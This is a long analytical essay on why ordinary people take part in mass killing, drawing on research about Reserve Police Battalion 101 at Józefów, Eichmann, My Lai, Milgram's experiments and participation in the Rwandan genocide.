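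The people with the most convictions may be the most impulsive rather than the cruellest. A callous man with good self-control can choose victims who won't complain, or find a job in which hurting people is legal. Once a man has a record, he may spend more time with other offenders, attract more attention from the police and find it harder to get work. Any of these could lead to further convictions even if his personality hasn't changed.

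The Swedish figures match the dispositional view's prediction that a few people do most of the harm, but they cover only violence that the state punishes. When a government orders violence, it can involve many people who would never have appeared in such a register.

### Where the traits come from

Psychologists often use twins to estimate how far genes explain differences in personality. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of those that vary between people. If callousness correlates at .70 between identical twins and at .40 between fraternal twins, doubling the difference gives a heritability of .60. This means that genetic differences account for 60% of the variation in callousness among the people studied. (These correlations are invented.)

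Viding, Blair and colleagues (2005), in *Evidence for Substantial Genetic Risk for Psychopathy in 7-Year-Olds*, studied about 3,700 pairs of British twins. Teachers rated how callous and unemotional each child was. Genes accounted for about two thirds of the difference between the most callous children and the average child.

Twin studies can overestimate heritability if parents and teachers treat identical twins more alike than fraternal ones. A teacher's impression of a seven-year-old is also only an early sign of the adult's personality. Even an accurate estimate would not mean that callousness is fixed at birth, because heritability describes differences between people under the conditions they live in. If every child in a country grew up with more violence, all of them might become more callous while the heritability stayed the same.

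Bad social conditions may contribute to “dark” personality traits. *Aversive societal conditions explain differences in “dark” personality across countries* (Zettler, Lilleholt and colleagues, 2025) compared D scores with corruption, inequality, poverty and violence, and found higher scores where these had been worse. The study used scores from 1.8 million people in 183 countries and another 144,000 people in the United States, according to the University of Copenhagen's *“Dark” personality thrives in societies with corruption and inequality* (2025). The university lists Indonesia, Mexico, Louisiana and Nevada among the places with higher scores, and Denmark, New Zealand, Utah and Vermont among those with lower scores.

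The relationship is at most moderate, which is how the university describes it. Zettler called it small but statistically significant in BBC Science Focus' *These are the countries with the darkest personalities, according to science*. With so many participants, even a very weak relationship would be statistically significant.

Zettler and colleagues used social conditions from about 20 years before people took the test, to reduce the chance that they were seeing the effect of personality on society instead of the reverse. This helps only partly, because a country that was corrupt 20 years ago is usually still corrupt, and ruthless people in an earlier generation may have helped make it so.

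People's answers may also reflect their circumstances more than their character. One statement on the questionnaire is that it is wise to keep information you can use against people later. In a country where officials demand bribes, an honest shopkeeper might agree because it is good advice. This would raise his D score even if he had no wish to harm anyone. A study that followed the same people as their conditions changed would be better evidence that harsh societies make people more callous.

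If societies do shape D, an adult's disposition comes partly from circumstances years earlier, so a dispositional explanation of cruelty can also be partly situational. Even a small increase in average D could matter, because it can greatly increase the number of people with extreme scores. Suppose D follows a bell curve and harsh conditions raise everyone's score by a fifth of a standard deviation, which few people would notice in their neighbours. The share of people more than two standard deviations above the old average would rise from 2.3% to 3.6%, an increase of more than half.

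## How ordinary police and soldiers came to commit massacres

Reserve Police Battalion 101 is the most closely studied example of men who killed on their government's orders. This German unit of about 500 men took part in the Holocaust in occupied Poland. Investigators in Hamburg questioned 210 of its former members in the 1960s and early 1970s, so historians know a good deal about who the men were and what choices they had.

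### The offer at Józefów

In *One Day in Jozefow*, Browning (1991) used the records of these interrogations to describe the battalion. Most of the men came from Hamburg, one of the least Nazi cities in Germany. Their average age was 39, and the army considered them too old for the front. More than 60% were working class, many of them dockers and truck drivers, and most of the others were salesmen or clerks. About a quarter belonged to the Nazi Party. All of them had grown up before Hitler took power, so they had known moral standards other than those of the Nazis.

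Early on 13 July 1942, the battalion arrived in the Polish village of Józefów, where about 1,800 Jews lived. Its commander was Major Wilhelm Trapp, a 53-year-old career policeman whom the men called "Papa Trapp". He had tears in his eyes as he told them to send the young Jewish men to a labour camp and shoot everyone else. He said he disliked the orders but that they came from above. Then he offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to the task.

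One man stepped forward, and his captain began to berate him. Trapp silenced the captain, and ten or twelve more men stepped forward. Together they made up about 2.5% of the battalion. One lieutenant had refused the day before and received a different assignment.

In the forest, each policeman in the first firing squads walked beside the person he was about to shoot. By evening the battalion had killed about 1,500 people, mostly women, children and the elderly. More men had dropped out during the day. Some asked their sergeant for other work, some stayed near the trucks and looked busy, and some could not continue after the first few shots. *Ordinary Men* (Browning, 2024; first published in 1992) estimates that 10% to 20% of the battalion, or about 50 to 100 men, never became killers. That would be several times as many as accepted Trapp's offer.

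Men who accepted the offer had to decide within moments and in front of everyone they served with. Those who dropped out later could often do so quietly, and by then they had seen what the shooting involved. When one sergeant repeated the offer to his assembled men, nobody accepted. In another unit, a man told his lieutenant that he was "very weak" and could not shoot, and the lieutenant let him go. These examples suggest that embarrassment kept some men in the firing squads. Private requests didn't always work, however, and one captain curtly refused several.

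Refusing had mild consequences. One man who did not shoot received extra guard duty and no promotion, and his officers considered him "no man". The lieutenant who had refused, whom Browning calls Buchmann, objected openly to the killings. Trapp protected Buchmann, who was later promoted in Hamburg. According to Browning, no defendant or lawyer in hundreds of postwar trials documented a case of severe punishment for refusing to kill unarmed civilians. Soldiers elsewhere may sincerely have feared such punishment, but that fear is a poor explanation for the killings by a battalion whose commander had offered to excuse men from shooting.

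After Józefów, the battalion cleared ghettos, forced people onto trains and searched the forests for Jews in hiding. Military History Matters' *The 'ordinary men' who committed mass murder* puts its victims at 38,000 murdered and another 45,000 deported to the Treblinka extermination camp. At the largest massacres, the policemen guarded the area while other units did the killing.

Browning divides the men into three groups. A core of increasingly enthusiastic killers volunteered for firing squads, a larger group killed when assigned to but did not seek opportunities to kill, and fewer than 20% refused or evaded the killing. He finds an "uncanny resemblance" between these groups and the guards in the Stanford prison experiment. But almost any group can be divided into the eager, the compliant and the reluctant, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the two cases had the same causes.

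### Whether the men wanted to kill Jews

Browning's main explanation is conformity. The battalion had to carry out the massacre even if some men refused, so a man who refused left the killing to his comrades. He also seemed to be accusing them of doing something wrong. Most refusers avoided this by saying they were too weak to kill, which left the others free to think of killing as a sign of strength. The men were living among a hostile population, so a man rejected by his comrades would have had nobody else to turn to.

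Daniel Goldhagen offered a different explanation in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996). According to *Ordinary Organizations* (Kühl, 2014), he argued that German culture had long contained an antisemitism focused on extermination, and that ordinary Germans did not want to refuse because they had concluded that Jews ought to die. Goldhagen's later book *Understanding Genocides* (2009) emphasises that the regime drafted reserve policemen without regard to their backgrounds or politics. This matters to his argument because the more typical the policemen were, the more their motives reveal about other Germans.

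The interrogations can't settle the dispute, because the policemen hardly mentioned antisemitism and were seldom asked about it. Browning left open whether it had been unimportant to them or too important to admit. The men also had good reason to hide any hatred. Mann (2012), in *Nazis, II*, notes that people accused of war crimes usually said they had been frightened, disciplined or minor parts of a bureaucracy, and that none admitted to enjoying killing.

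One policeman at Józefów asked to stop after discovering that his second victim was a Jewish mother from the German city of Kassel. If he had only wanted Jews to die, her being German should have made no difference. Members of his battalion also killed 78 Poles in the town of Talcyn, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Nazi Perpetrators*, so hatred of Jews can't explain everything they did. Many of the people who cleared the ghettos were Ukrainians, Latvians and Lithuanians, who had not grown up in German culture.

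Goldhagen could reply that the foreign auxiliaries had motives of their own. The Germans had recruited them from prisoner-of-war camps, and volunteering was a way to get out of the camps. Their participation shows that people could take part in the Holocaust without a specifically German hatred of Jews, but not that the German policemen lacked it. Browning answered Goldhagen in an afterword to a later edition of his own book, pointing out that the battalion had included some young men from Luxembourg. They apparently behaved much like their German comrades, though there is little evidence about them.

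The horror that most of the policemen felt at first is compatible with hatred, so it is weaker evidence against Goldhagen than it may seem. Goldhagen describes Martin Mundschütz, a committed Nazi in a killing unit who had a nervous breakdown and begged his commander, an SS colonel, to transfer him. The colonel sent him home, and the SS later considered his application for membership without holding his refusal against him. Mundschütz approved of the killing but could not bear to do it. The same may be true of some of the men who felt sick in the forest at Józefów.

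This example also weakens the case for a close link between conviction and killing. Mundschütz believed in the cause but stopped killing, while Trapp wept over his orders and still had his men carry them out. Conviction may have made killing easier for many people, but it wasn't always necessary or sufficient.

Formal indoctrination probably explains little. Browning examined about 200 issues of the weekly circulars the police produced for ideological training and found few articles about Jews. None of the surviving material prepared policemen to shoot unarmed women and children, and the most thorough pamphlet on race appeared in 1943, after the battalion had done most of its killing. But the men had heard a decade of public propaganda, and one lieutenant admitted to "a certain aversion" to Jews. Browning thinks such attitudes placed Jews outside the community the men felt any obligation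 to. That would have made it much easier to conform, even for men who had no wish to kill.

According to Kühl, historians generally considered Goldhagen's single-cause explanation too weak, both as a theory and on the evidence. Browning's account is more plausible, but it relies partly on the men's own explanations, and admitting to a fear of looking like a coward is less damaging than admitting to hatred of the victims.

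### How an organisation uses people with different motives

Kühl, a sociologist, thinks that Browning and Goldhagen both overlooked how an organisation can get people to do the same thing for different reasons. Goldhagen assumed that the killers' motives matched the aim of the organisation they served. Browning listed many motives, such as ambition and peer pressure, without explaining how they fitted together.

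Members of a police force can do the same job for different reasons. Delivery drivers may work for the wages or because they like being on the road, but they all accept that delivering parcels is part of the job, whether or not they care about parcels. Police likewise accept a wide range of duties, often without knowing in advance what these will be. Battalion 101 could put an antisemite, a man who wanted a promotion and a man who was afraid of seeming weak in the same cordon without having to make them agree with one another.

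Kühl argues that even departures from the rules contributed to the killing. Looting was against regulations, but it gave men another reason to take part. Unauthorised brutality made it easier for them to kill. Men who asked to be excused because of weakness or illness didn't challenge the orders, so the others could carry on.

His main evidence is that members of armies, police forces, militias and similar state organisations carried out more than 99% of the killings of Jews. As far as anyone knows, very few of them continued to kill after they left. This is good evidence that most had no lasting desire to kill, or at least none strong enough to act on without the state's protection. But it doesn't separate the effect of membership from the effects of the weapons, access to victims and impunity that the state also provided. Anyone who kept killing on their own after the war would have risked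 prison.

Kühl's theory explains how the battalion managed to kill so many people better than it explains why one policeman shot and another refused. If 80% of the men at Józefów had refused, instead of at most 20%, the remaining 100 could still have killed all 1,500 victims by shooting 15 people each. Browning's conclusion that Trapp's offer "did not matter" is right for the victims, but the offer mattered to the men who accepted it because they did not become murderers that day.

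### How ordinary the killers were

The men of Battalion 101 were not a random sample of perpetrators. In 2000 the sociologist Michael Mann published an analysis of the biographies of 1,581 presumed German war criminals. The Wilson Quarterly's *'Ordinary' Mass Murderers?* reports that he found them clustered towards the "real Nazi" end of the spectrum. Most had some earlier Nazi record, and the share was highest in the upper ranks. Of the men whose prewar records he could find, a third had taken part in serious violence or had a reputation as fanatical Nazis.

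Strongly over-represented groups included Germans from territories lost after the First World War and from threatened border regions, where nationalist resentment was often stronger. A review in Chronicles quotes Mann's finding that professionals and state employees were also heavily over-represented. About a tenth of the sample seemed relatively ordinary, mainly women, Germans from the Czech Sudetenland, and ethnic Germans abroad whom the Nazis recruited only after invading their countries.

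A sample of presumed war criminals is likely to make perpetrators seem more unusual than they were. Prosecutors look for people who gave orders or were conspicuously cruel, and witnesses remember them best. Only 18 men from Battalion 101, less than 4% of its members, stood trial in the two sets of proceedings that Jewish Virtual Library describes.

Mann's own figures for the battalion show how large the bias could be. He found that 38% of the policemen were party members, about twice the rate among German men, compared with 10 of the 13 (77%) who were convicted of war crimes. An estimate of party membership based only on the convicted men would be about twice the true figure. Party members may have killed more willingly, which would explain part of the gap, but rank probably explains much of it too. Browning's figures show that 22 of 32 non-commissioned officers belonged to the party, as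 did 8 of the 10 officers whose membership he gives. Prosecutors who concentrated on leaders would therefore have convicted mostly party members.

Browning estimates that 25% of the ordinary policemen belonged to the Nazi Party, while Mann gives 38% for the battalion. Including officers and sergeants raises Browning's figure only to about 30%, so he and Mann probably used different records. Even 25% was high for men who were mostly working class, and Browning suspects that the police preferred party members when they drafted reservists. According to Military History Matters, the share was unremarkable because millions of Germans joined the party to help their careers.

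Other parts of the killing programme relied on deliberate selection. Browning cites research showing that the SS took great care in choosing officers for the Einsatzgruppen, the mobile units that shot Jews in the Soviet Union. Gitta Sereny, who studied the commandant of Treblinka, concluded that 96 of the roughly 400 people in the Nazi programme for killing disabled people were carefully chosen to move to the death camps. John Steiner, who studied former SS members, thought that violent people had selected themselves by volunteering for the SS, but that most of them obeyed the law again after the war.

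The evidence fits a mixture of people better than either extreme. Mann concludes that even in Battalion 101, experienced Nazis and men already used to violence directed the newcomers, which is compatible with Browning's account of the lower ranks. An ordinary policeman's situation therefore depended partly on other people's dispositions, since a convinced Nazi in command creates very different pressures from a commander who weeps. The New York Review of Books notes that later research has largely confirmed that ordinary German men, including many in the regular army, became mass killers.

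Neither Mann nor Browning could give these men a personality test, so they relied on records, which contain much more about the men's politics and occupations than about their callousness. Mann notes that court psychologists usually found the few defendants they examined sane, and that most camp survivors remembered only a handful of guards as noticeably disturbed sadists. But a man can be callous without being disturbed, so "ordinary" here mostly means ordinary in age, class and mental health.

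### How killing became easier

Except for a few veterans, the men of Battalion 101 had never been in combat before the massacre at Józefów. Browning therefore argues that the killing brutalised them, rather than any earlier experience of war.

Before the killing started, Trapp justified it to the men by reminding them that bombs were falling on women and children in Germany. Some witnesses also remembered him saying that the village's Jews had helped partisans. A doctor then showed the first firing squads where to aim, and by midday someone had brought alcohol. The men barely ate that evening but drank heavily, and afterwards they avoided talking about what they had done.

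Later operations divided the labour. The policemen usually surrounded a ghetto while auxiliaries drove people out of their homes and shot those who could not walk. Trains then took the victims to Treblinka, where others killed them out of the policemen's sight. Decades later, the men still spoke of Józefów with horror but described the deportations with detachment. They often said they had "only" been in the cordon, although the deportations killed more people than all the battalion's shootings.

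When the men had to shoot again, they found it easier. Many who had been horrified at Józefów later volunteered casually for firing squads. Lieutenant Gnade, one of the battalion's officers, had once hurried his men away from Minsk to avoid taking part in killing, but he later learned to enjoy it. Alcohol helped the others continue. One policeman who did not drink said that most of his comrades drank so much because such a life was unbearable sober.

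Ervin Staub calls this kind of process a continuum of destruction. People who harm someone want to keep thinking of themselves as decent, so they look for reasons why the victim deserved it. Those reasons make more serious harm seem acceptable next time, and they then have to justify that harm too. A society can escalate in the same way, for example from insults to discriminatory laws, then violence. In *Obedience in Perspective*, Mastroianni explains that Staub's account begins with difficult conditions, such as economic or political upheaval, which frustrate people's needs for security and self-esteem. A country is more likely to respond to these conditions with violence if it has a history of devaluing a minority or of strong respect for authority.

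The Józefów massacre doesn't perfectly fit the idea of small steps. German society had moved gradually towards genocide over a decade, but these policemen went from police duties to mass murder in a morning. For many of them, the first killing was the worst, and later operations seemed easier by comparison.

Sorting may also explain part of the apparent hardening. Men who refused at Józefów could usually stay out of later shootings, and officers filled small firing squads with volunteers or with men they knew were willing. The average shooter would therefore have become more willing even if nobody had changed. But sorting can't explain Gnade or the men who were horrified at first and later volunteered, so at least some men did change.

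### Eichmann and the banality of evil

Adolf Eichmann organised deportations from an office and did not have to shoot anyone. Hannah Arendt, who reported on his trial, described him as an ambitious official who did not think about what he was doing, rather than a fanatic or a sadist. She called this the banality of evil. Milgram's experiments seemed to support this view.

Later research has largely rejected Arendt's portrait of Eichmann. In *Beyond the Banality of Evil*, the criminologist Augustine Brannigan (2013) reports that Eichmann's biographer David Cesarani argued that Arendt and Milgram had together misled a generation of scholars. Brannigan cites Cesarani and others to show that Eichmann and the police units had much more freedom of action than the picture of obedient officials suggests. Kühl thinks Arendt failed because she imagined a bureaucracy as a machine with people as cogs,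 when real organisations depend on members who show initiative.

The philosopher Bettina Stangneth added evidence from before Eichmann's capture. In Argentina in the 1950s, Eichmann talked at length to a group of Nazi sympathisers, and some of the conversations survive on tape. He presented himself as a committed fighter for his people and regretted that the Nazis had not killed more Jews.

Eichmann had reasons to adapt his story to each audience. In Jerusalem he was on trial for his life and wanted to look like a minor official, while in Argentina he may have wanted to impress old comrades. But a man who didn't care about the Nazi cause would be unlikely to boast to other Nazis about mass murder, so the Argentina recordings are strong evidence that he believed in it.

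Arendt's mistake about Eichmann does not show that every official was a fanatic. A clerk who scheduled trains could contribute to thousands of deaths for a salary, without hating anyone or seeing a victim. Arendt also wrote that "under conditions of terror most people will comply but some people will not" (quoted in *Hearts of darkness*, Roth, 2004).

### My Lai

On 16 March 1968, American soldiers killed several hundred unarmed villagers at My Lai in South Vietnam. The US Army put the death toll at 347, and the Vietnamese memorial lists 504. The soldiers, from Charlie Company, had lost comrades to mines and booby traps and expected to find enemy fighters, but they met no resistance. Lieutenant William Calley ordered some of his men to shoot groups of captured villagers and fired on them himself. He was the only person convicted.

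Some of the soldiers at My Lai refused to shoot. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed between the soldiers and a group of villagers, told his two crewmen to fire on the Americans if they attacked, and arranged for other helicopters to fly the villagers to safety. These three men are the best-known people who intervened. There is no reliable count of how many soldiers shot and how many refused, so My Lai can't be compared with Browning's estimate for Battalion 101.

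Browning distinguishes "battlefield frenzy", in which soldiers take revenge after losing comrades, from "atrocity by policy", in which a government plans the killing. He places My Lai in the first category and Józefów in the second. The distinction is useful because the policemen at Józefów had no dead comrades to avenge. But frenzy is only part of the explanation for My Lai, where an officer had people rounded up and ordered soldiers to shoot them.

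Unlike the soldiers on the ground, Thompson did not belong to Charlie Company, so he had less to fear from its disapproval, and he could see from the air that the victims were unarmed. He was also unusually brave, since other people saw the bodies and did much less. His intervention is easiest to explain by both his situation and his character.

### How far the obedience experiments fit

Some of Milgram's results match what happened in Battalion 101. His participants obeyed less when they were close to the learner, and more policemen dropped out once they had to shoot someone at close range. Nearly all of his participants cooperated when someone else pressed the lever, and the policemen felt little responsibility when others did the killing. Some of his participants secretly gave weaker shocks when the experimenter was out of the room. Policemen similarly claimed to have spared people when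 nobody was watching, although they had an obvious motive to claim this.

In other respects, Józefów was very different from Milgram's experiments. Trapp was a weak authority who told some of his men that they didn't have to take part. Almost none of Milgram's participants gave the maximum shock when they were free to choose the level, but at least 80% of the men at Józefów killed people.

The policemen at Józefów may have taken part in the shooting partly because refusing would not have saved anyone. Their comrades would have shot the same people without them, whereas a participant who walked out of Milgram's laboratory ended the learner's apparent suffering. A policeman could easily tell himself that refusing would only make his comrades' work harder.

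Seeing others refuse also had a different effect at Józefów than in Milgram's laboratory. Most of Milgram's participants refused to continue after two other "teachers" had refused. At Józefów, a dozen men refused in front of the whole battalion, yet almost everyone else stayed. But the two "teachers" were the participant's only peers, whereas the policemen who refused left nearly 500 others standing in line. If people follow the majority around them, the same tendency would encourage refusal in the laboratory and killing at Józefów.

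Roth defends a situational explanation of this kind, relying on Milgram and on Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people often agreed with a group's obviously wrong answers about the length of a line. He says that any explanation of genocide has to solve the "choice problem" of why people took part when they could have refused, and the "smile problem" of why many did so with enthusiasm. Conformity is a good answer to the first but a weaker answer to the second, because a man who kills only to fit in has no need to volunteer or to enjoy it. Habituation could explain some of the enthusiasm, but so could hatred and a taste for cruelty.

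Roth also claims that if one of the structural, situational and intentional explanations is true, the others are irrelevant. That seems wrong. A government can create a killing unit, peer pressure can make its reluctant members take part, and hatred can make others do more than anyone asked.

Mastroianni, a psychologist at the US Air Force Academy, thinks obedience explains too little of the Holocaust to be its main psychological explanation. He quotes Thomas Blass, Milgram's biographer, who accepted that Milgram's work might explain dutiful participation but not more zealous cruelty. Milgram claimed in 1979 that any medium-sized American town could supply enough staff for a system of death camps. His experiments can't support a claim that strong because they lasted about an hour, the experimenter promised that the shocks would do no permanent damage, and nobody had taught the participants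 to despise the learner.

Mastroianni also asks why destructive obedience is not more common outside the laboratory if it is so easy to produce. This objection is less convincing, because most people never receive an order to kill civilians. His comparison of Italy and the Netherlands is more interesting. Most Italian Jews survived German occupation while most Dutch Jews did not, and he suggests that differences in culture and history may have mattered more than the similar situation. But the two situations were less similar than his argument requires, because the Germans occupied the Netherlands in 1940 and Italy only in 1943, which gave them much less time to find and deport Italian Jews.

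## Who took part in the Rwandan genocide and who did most of the killing

Many of the killers in Rwanda in 1994 were farmers, unlike the men who killed at Józefów and My Lai, who belonged to a police battalion and an army company. These farmers attacked their neighbours with machetes and clubs, while most of the other farmers did not join in. Researchers can therefore estimate how common participation was in a whole population, and compare participants with non-participants from the same hillside.

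Rwanda's Hutu-led government had been fighting a mainly Tutsi rebel army since 1990. On 6 April 1994, missiles brought down President Juvénal Habyarimana's plane. Hutu extremists seized power and set out to exterminate the Tutsi minority. In about 100 days, soldiers, militiamen and civilians killed at least 500,000 people. Most of the dead were Tutsi, but the killers also murdered Hutu who opposed the genocide or refused to take part.

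The best evidence on who took part in the genocide comes from a national survey of prisoners and from the gacaca courts, in which local communities tried their own members. These courts heard almost 2 million cases between 2002 and 2012, according to the Mershon Center's *Genocide, Justice, and Rwanda's Gacaca Courts*. Their verdicts are useful but imperfect, because some people intimidated witnesses or made false accusations, and others falsely confessed to get shorter sentences.

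### How many people took part

Straus (2004), in *How many perpetrators were there in the Rwandan genocide?*, counted as a perpetrator anyone who joined an attack meant to kill or seriously injure a civilian, even if they struck nobody. He left out people who only looted or went on night patrols.

In 2002 he interviewed 210 prisoners in 15 prisons, whom he chose mostly at random from those who had confessed and been sentenced. He asked how many people had taken part in their attack and how many cellules they came from. A cellule was the smallest administrative unit, and Rwanda had about 6,300 of them. The average attack involved 116 people, with 22 from each cellule. Only one man said he had attacked alone.

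Straus calculated that genocide occurred in 5,852 cellules, which gives about 129,000 attackers at 22 attackers per cellule. But different people joined in on different days, so he raised that number to between 30 and 35 per cellule. He then added 10,000 soldiers and militiamen and subtracted a little for areas that had few Tutsi or that the rebels captured early. His final estimate was 175,000 to 210,000 people, or 14% to 17% of Hutu men aged 18 to 54.

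The increase from 22 to 30 or more is an informed guess, and it accounts for between a quarter and more than a third of the total. The estimate therefore needed an independent check, which the courts later provided.

Brehm, Uggen and Gasanabo (2014), in *Genocide, Justice, and Rwanda's Gacaca Courts*, wrote that more than one million people had participated. This need not contradict Straus, because the gacaca courts tried people for property crimes, such as looting a dead neighbour's house, as well as for violence. Nyseth Nzitatira and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Participation in the 1994 Genocide in Rwanda*, separated the two kinds of crime.

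| Estimate | Whom it counts | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Some Rwandan officials, as quoted by Straus | "Perpetrators", without a definition | 3 million |
| Nyseth Nzitatira and colleagues | Everyone found guilty, including of property crimes | 847,000 to 888,000 |
| Nyseth Nzitatira and colleagues | People found guilty of violence | 229,000 to 234,000 |
| Straus | People who joined an attack on a civilian | 175,000 to 210,000 |

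Most of the gap between Straus's estimate and the courts' figures disappears when only violent crimes are counted. If everyone guilty of violence had been a Hutu man aged 18 to 54, they would have made up about 18% or 19% of that group. The true share was lower, because some were women, teenagers or older men. Straus relied on prisoners' memories of how large their groups were, while the courts relied on what neighbours said about particular people. These methods are likely to go wrong in different ways, so it is reassuring that their results are close.

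Other estimates are somewhat higher. LSE's *Social networks and close quarters* reports political scientist Omar McDoom's finding that one in four Hutu men organised or committed violence, but even by that estimate three quarters did neither. The claim of three million perpetrators would mean that virtually every Hutu adult was a criminal.

### How concentrated the killing was

The prisoners in Straus's survey admitted to killing an average of 0.7 people each. Many had gone along with a group in which someone else did the killing.

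In an illustration using this number, Straus assumed there were 200,000 perpetrators, of whom 180,000 were ordinary civilians and 20,000 were soldiers, militiamen and unusually zealous killers. If the civilians killed 0.7 people each, they would have killed 126,000 of the 500,000 victims, or about 25%. The other 10% of perpetrators would have killed the remaining 75%, or about 19 people each.

Straus did not expect the exact numbers to be right, and the result is sensitive to them. People who confess to murder have a motive to admit to fewer victims than they had. If the civilians really killed 1.4 people each, they did half of the killing. If there were 800,000 victims instead of 500,000, the share of the most active 10% rises to 84%. The economist Thorsten Rogall made a rough calculation in which armed groups were about 10% of the perpetrators and did at least 83% of the killing. This is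 so close to the 84% from Straus's numbers that it may not be independent evidence.

The court records show much less concentration. According to Nyseth Nzitatira and colleagues, 11% of offenders accounted for 25% of the violent crimes. Violent convictions in peacetime Sweden were far more concentrated, although they covered three decades instead of three months.

The two Rwandan results are compatible because one conviction can cover any number of victims. A soldier who threw grenades into a crowded church might have one conviction, while a farmer who took part in two beatings might have two. Many of the worst killers also never faced a gacaca court because they had died, fled abroad or appeared before the international tribunal in Tanzania. The court figures therefore probably understate how unevenly the killing was spread among the perpetrators.

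A minority therefore probably did most of the killing, but this doesn't show that they had unusual personalities. Human Rights Watch notes that some professional soldiers fired machine guns or grenade launchers into crowds and may each have killed dozens or hundreds of people, while groups with clubs or sharpened bamboo sometimes killed one person together. Straus's 20,000 included both men whose job was to kill and men who were eager to, and nobody knows how many there were of each.

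### Who joined in and who did not

*Age, Gender, and the Crime of Crimes* (Nyseth Brehm, Uggen and Gasanabo, 2016) found that the most common age among gacaca defendants was 34 at the time of the genocide, whereas most crime peaks in adolescence and early adulthood. Nearly 90% of those found guilty were men. The men who took part were apparently not mainly the impulsive young men who commit most violence in peacetime.

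In *Who killed in Rwanda's genocide?*, McDoom (2013) studied one community, Tare, where his assistants mapped the homes of all 3,426 residents. Of the 853 Hutu men aged 15 or over, 188 (22%) were suspects and 91 (11%) were convicts. After adjusting for age and sex, McDoom found that heads of households had at least six times the odds of participating that other people had. This is hard to reconcile with the theory that men take part in violence because they have no family to support and little to lose.

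People were more likely to participate if more of their neighbours did. For each extra percentage point of convicts among the people living within 100 metres, a person's own odds of being a convict rose by 4%. McDoom thinks this shows social influence, in which neighbours press or encourage one another to join. He also found that living near Tutsi didn't make people less likely to attack them.

The pattern fits McDoom's explanation less neatly than he suggests. Influence should weaken with distance, but the odds rose by 20% for each extra percentage point of participants within 200 metres, five times the increase for 100 metres, and the effect disappeared at 300 metres. McDoom also reports that each extra percentage point of participants in a person's own household raised the odds by more than 20%. But this result relies on very few people. On average, only 0.56% of the other people in a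 convict's household were also convicts, so no more than a handful of the 91 convicts can have lived with another one.

The clusters could also have a dispositional explanation. Rwandan men usually built their homes on inherited land, close to their parents and brothers, so neighbours were often relatives, who share genes and an upbringing as well as conversations. McDoom assumes that people learn a willingness to take part in violence from others and do not inherit it. He may be mostly right, but twin studies of callousness give a reason not to take this for granted, and his map can't be used to test it. He acknowledges that some characteristic he didn't measure could explain the clusters.

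McDoom's work on social networks supports the same conclusion as his map. LSE reports that killers had much bigger networks than people who didn't take part. A man who knows more people has more chances to be asked to join and more people to disappoint if he refuses. But McDoom also found a small core of organisers whose influence depended more on their individual characteristics than on their connections, so networks may explain who followed better than who led.

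According to McDoom, the economist Philip Verwimp found in 2005 that neither literacy nor the amount of land a household owned predicted participation. People who rented land from others or worked as unskilled labourers were more likely to take part, but so were people who rented out land or employed labourers. Poorer men may have hoped to gain a victim's land, while better-off men may have wanted to protect what they had.

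### Pressure from other Hutu

The prisoners Straus interviewed most often said that officials, local leaders or groups of men had come to their homes or stopped them on the road and told them to join. Straus concluded that pressure from other Hutu was a central cause of mass participation. Nearly 70% of the perpetrators he interviewed had a Tutsi relative, so a lifelong refusal to associate with Tutsi can't explain what most of them did.

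But prisoners have a reason to say that someone forced them to take part. Straus considered the interviews least reliable on motives, relations with Tutsi and numbers of victims. His sample also included few of the worst killers, for much the same reasons as the court records do, and no soldiers who had been on active duty. His findings about motives apply mainly to the many participants who killed few people or none, and much less to the minority who killed most of the victims.

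The political scientist Lee Ann Fujii reached a similar conclusion in *Killing Neighbors* (2009), based on long interviews in prisons and two rural communities. She argues that ethnic hatred and fear don't adequately explain why people joined. Leaders used family ties to recruit men, who then tended to do what their group did. The same ties could also lead people to avoid violence, since they sometimes protected Tutsi friends.

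*Rwanda's Ordinary Killers* (McDoom, 2005) gives more weight to beliefs. It argues that mass participation required a widespread belief that Tutsi had oppressed Hutu in the past and were fighting to do so again. The state's commitment to the killing then provided a trigger and a promise of impunity. People then killed for various reasons, including coercion, opportunism, conformity and racism. This seems more plausible than explaining the killing by pressure or hatred alone. A man needs less pressure to attack Tutsi if he believes they want to enslave him, but threats from his neighbours may make him join even without that belief.

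### People who both killed and rescued

In Rwanda, some people killed one day and saved someone the next, which should not happen if a lasting disposition determined who killed. Luft (2015), in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of Action at the Micro Level of Genocide*, collected examples from 31 interviews published by other researchers and compared them with human rights reports and trial records.

Fujii interviewed one of these men, Olivier, whom she described as "every bit the willing executioner". Yet when Olivier came across a neighbour's son trying to escape, he showed the boy a safe path. He explained that he had been alone, and that anyone who wanted to save a person in front of the group would be told to kill that person himself. Another man agreed to lead an attack on Tutsi because an official would spare the man's parents-in-law only if he did.

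People could also pay to stay out of the killing. A wealthy man called Fréderic paid a local organiser 7,000 francs, about $35, to leave him alone. Others said the usual fine for staying away was 2,000 francs. Some poor men may therefore have joined because they couldn't afford to refuse, which would produce a link between poverty and violence even if poor men were no more willing to kill than richer men.

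Luft also compares Butare and Giti. Butare stayed mostly peaceful for two weeks, until extremists murdered its moderate prefect and brought in killers from outside. People who had resisted began to take part after seeing what happened to others who resisted. In Giti, where the mayor opposed the killing and extremists never arrived, most Tutsi survived. But the rebels captured Giti quickly, so its people had less time to become involved. McDoom told LSE that violence began early even in some places where local officials opposed it, which suggests that part of the pressure came from below.

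Luft's cases show that a label such as "perpetrator" can hide much variation in one person's behaviour. They can't show how common such variation was, because the 31 interviews are not a representative sample and a killer has good reason to remember the person he saved. They also don't rule out the influence of dispositions. Olivier may have been unusually willing to kill strangers and still have cared about a boy he knew.

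### What radio added

The radio station RTLM broadcast hatred of Tutsi and encouraged people to kill them. In a 2014 article, *Propaganda and Conflict*, the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott estimated the broadcasts' effect by comparing villages that could receive the station with nearby villages where hills blocked the signal. Because the location of the hills had nothing to do with politics, the two groups of villages should otherwise have been similar.

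David Yanagizawa-Drott found more prosecutions for violence in villages with better reception of the radio station RTLM, and attributed about 10% of participation, or some 51,000 perpetrators, to the station. Much of its effect on militia violence came from reception in neighbouring villages, possibly because listeners drew in people who could not hear the broadcasts.

The percentage is more useful than the number of people, because the 51,000 comes from a total of about 510,000, more than twice as many people as Nyseth Nzitatira and colleagues count as found guilty of violence. Ten per cent of their count would be about 23,000. Yanagizawa-Drott had to use prosecutions to measure violence and reception maps to measure who could listen. Villages with good reception might have differed in other ways, such as how easily militias could reach them, although he adjusted for several features of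 the terrain.

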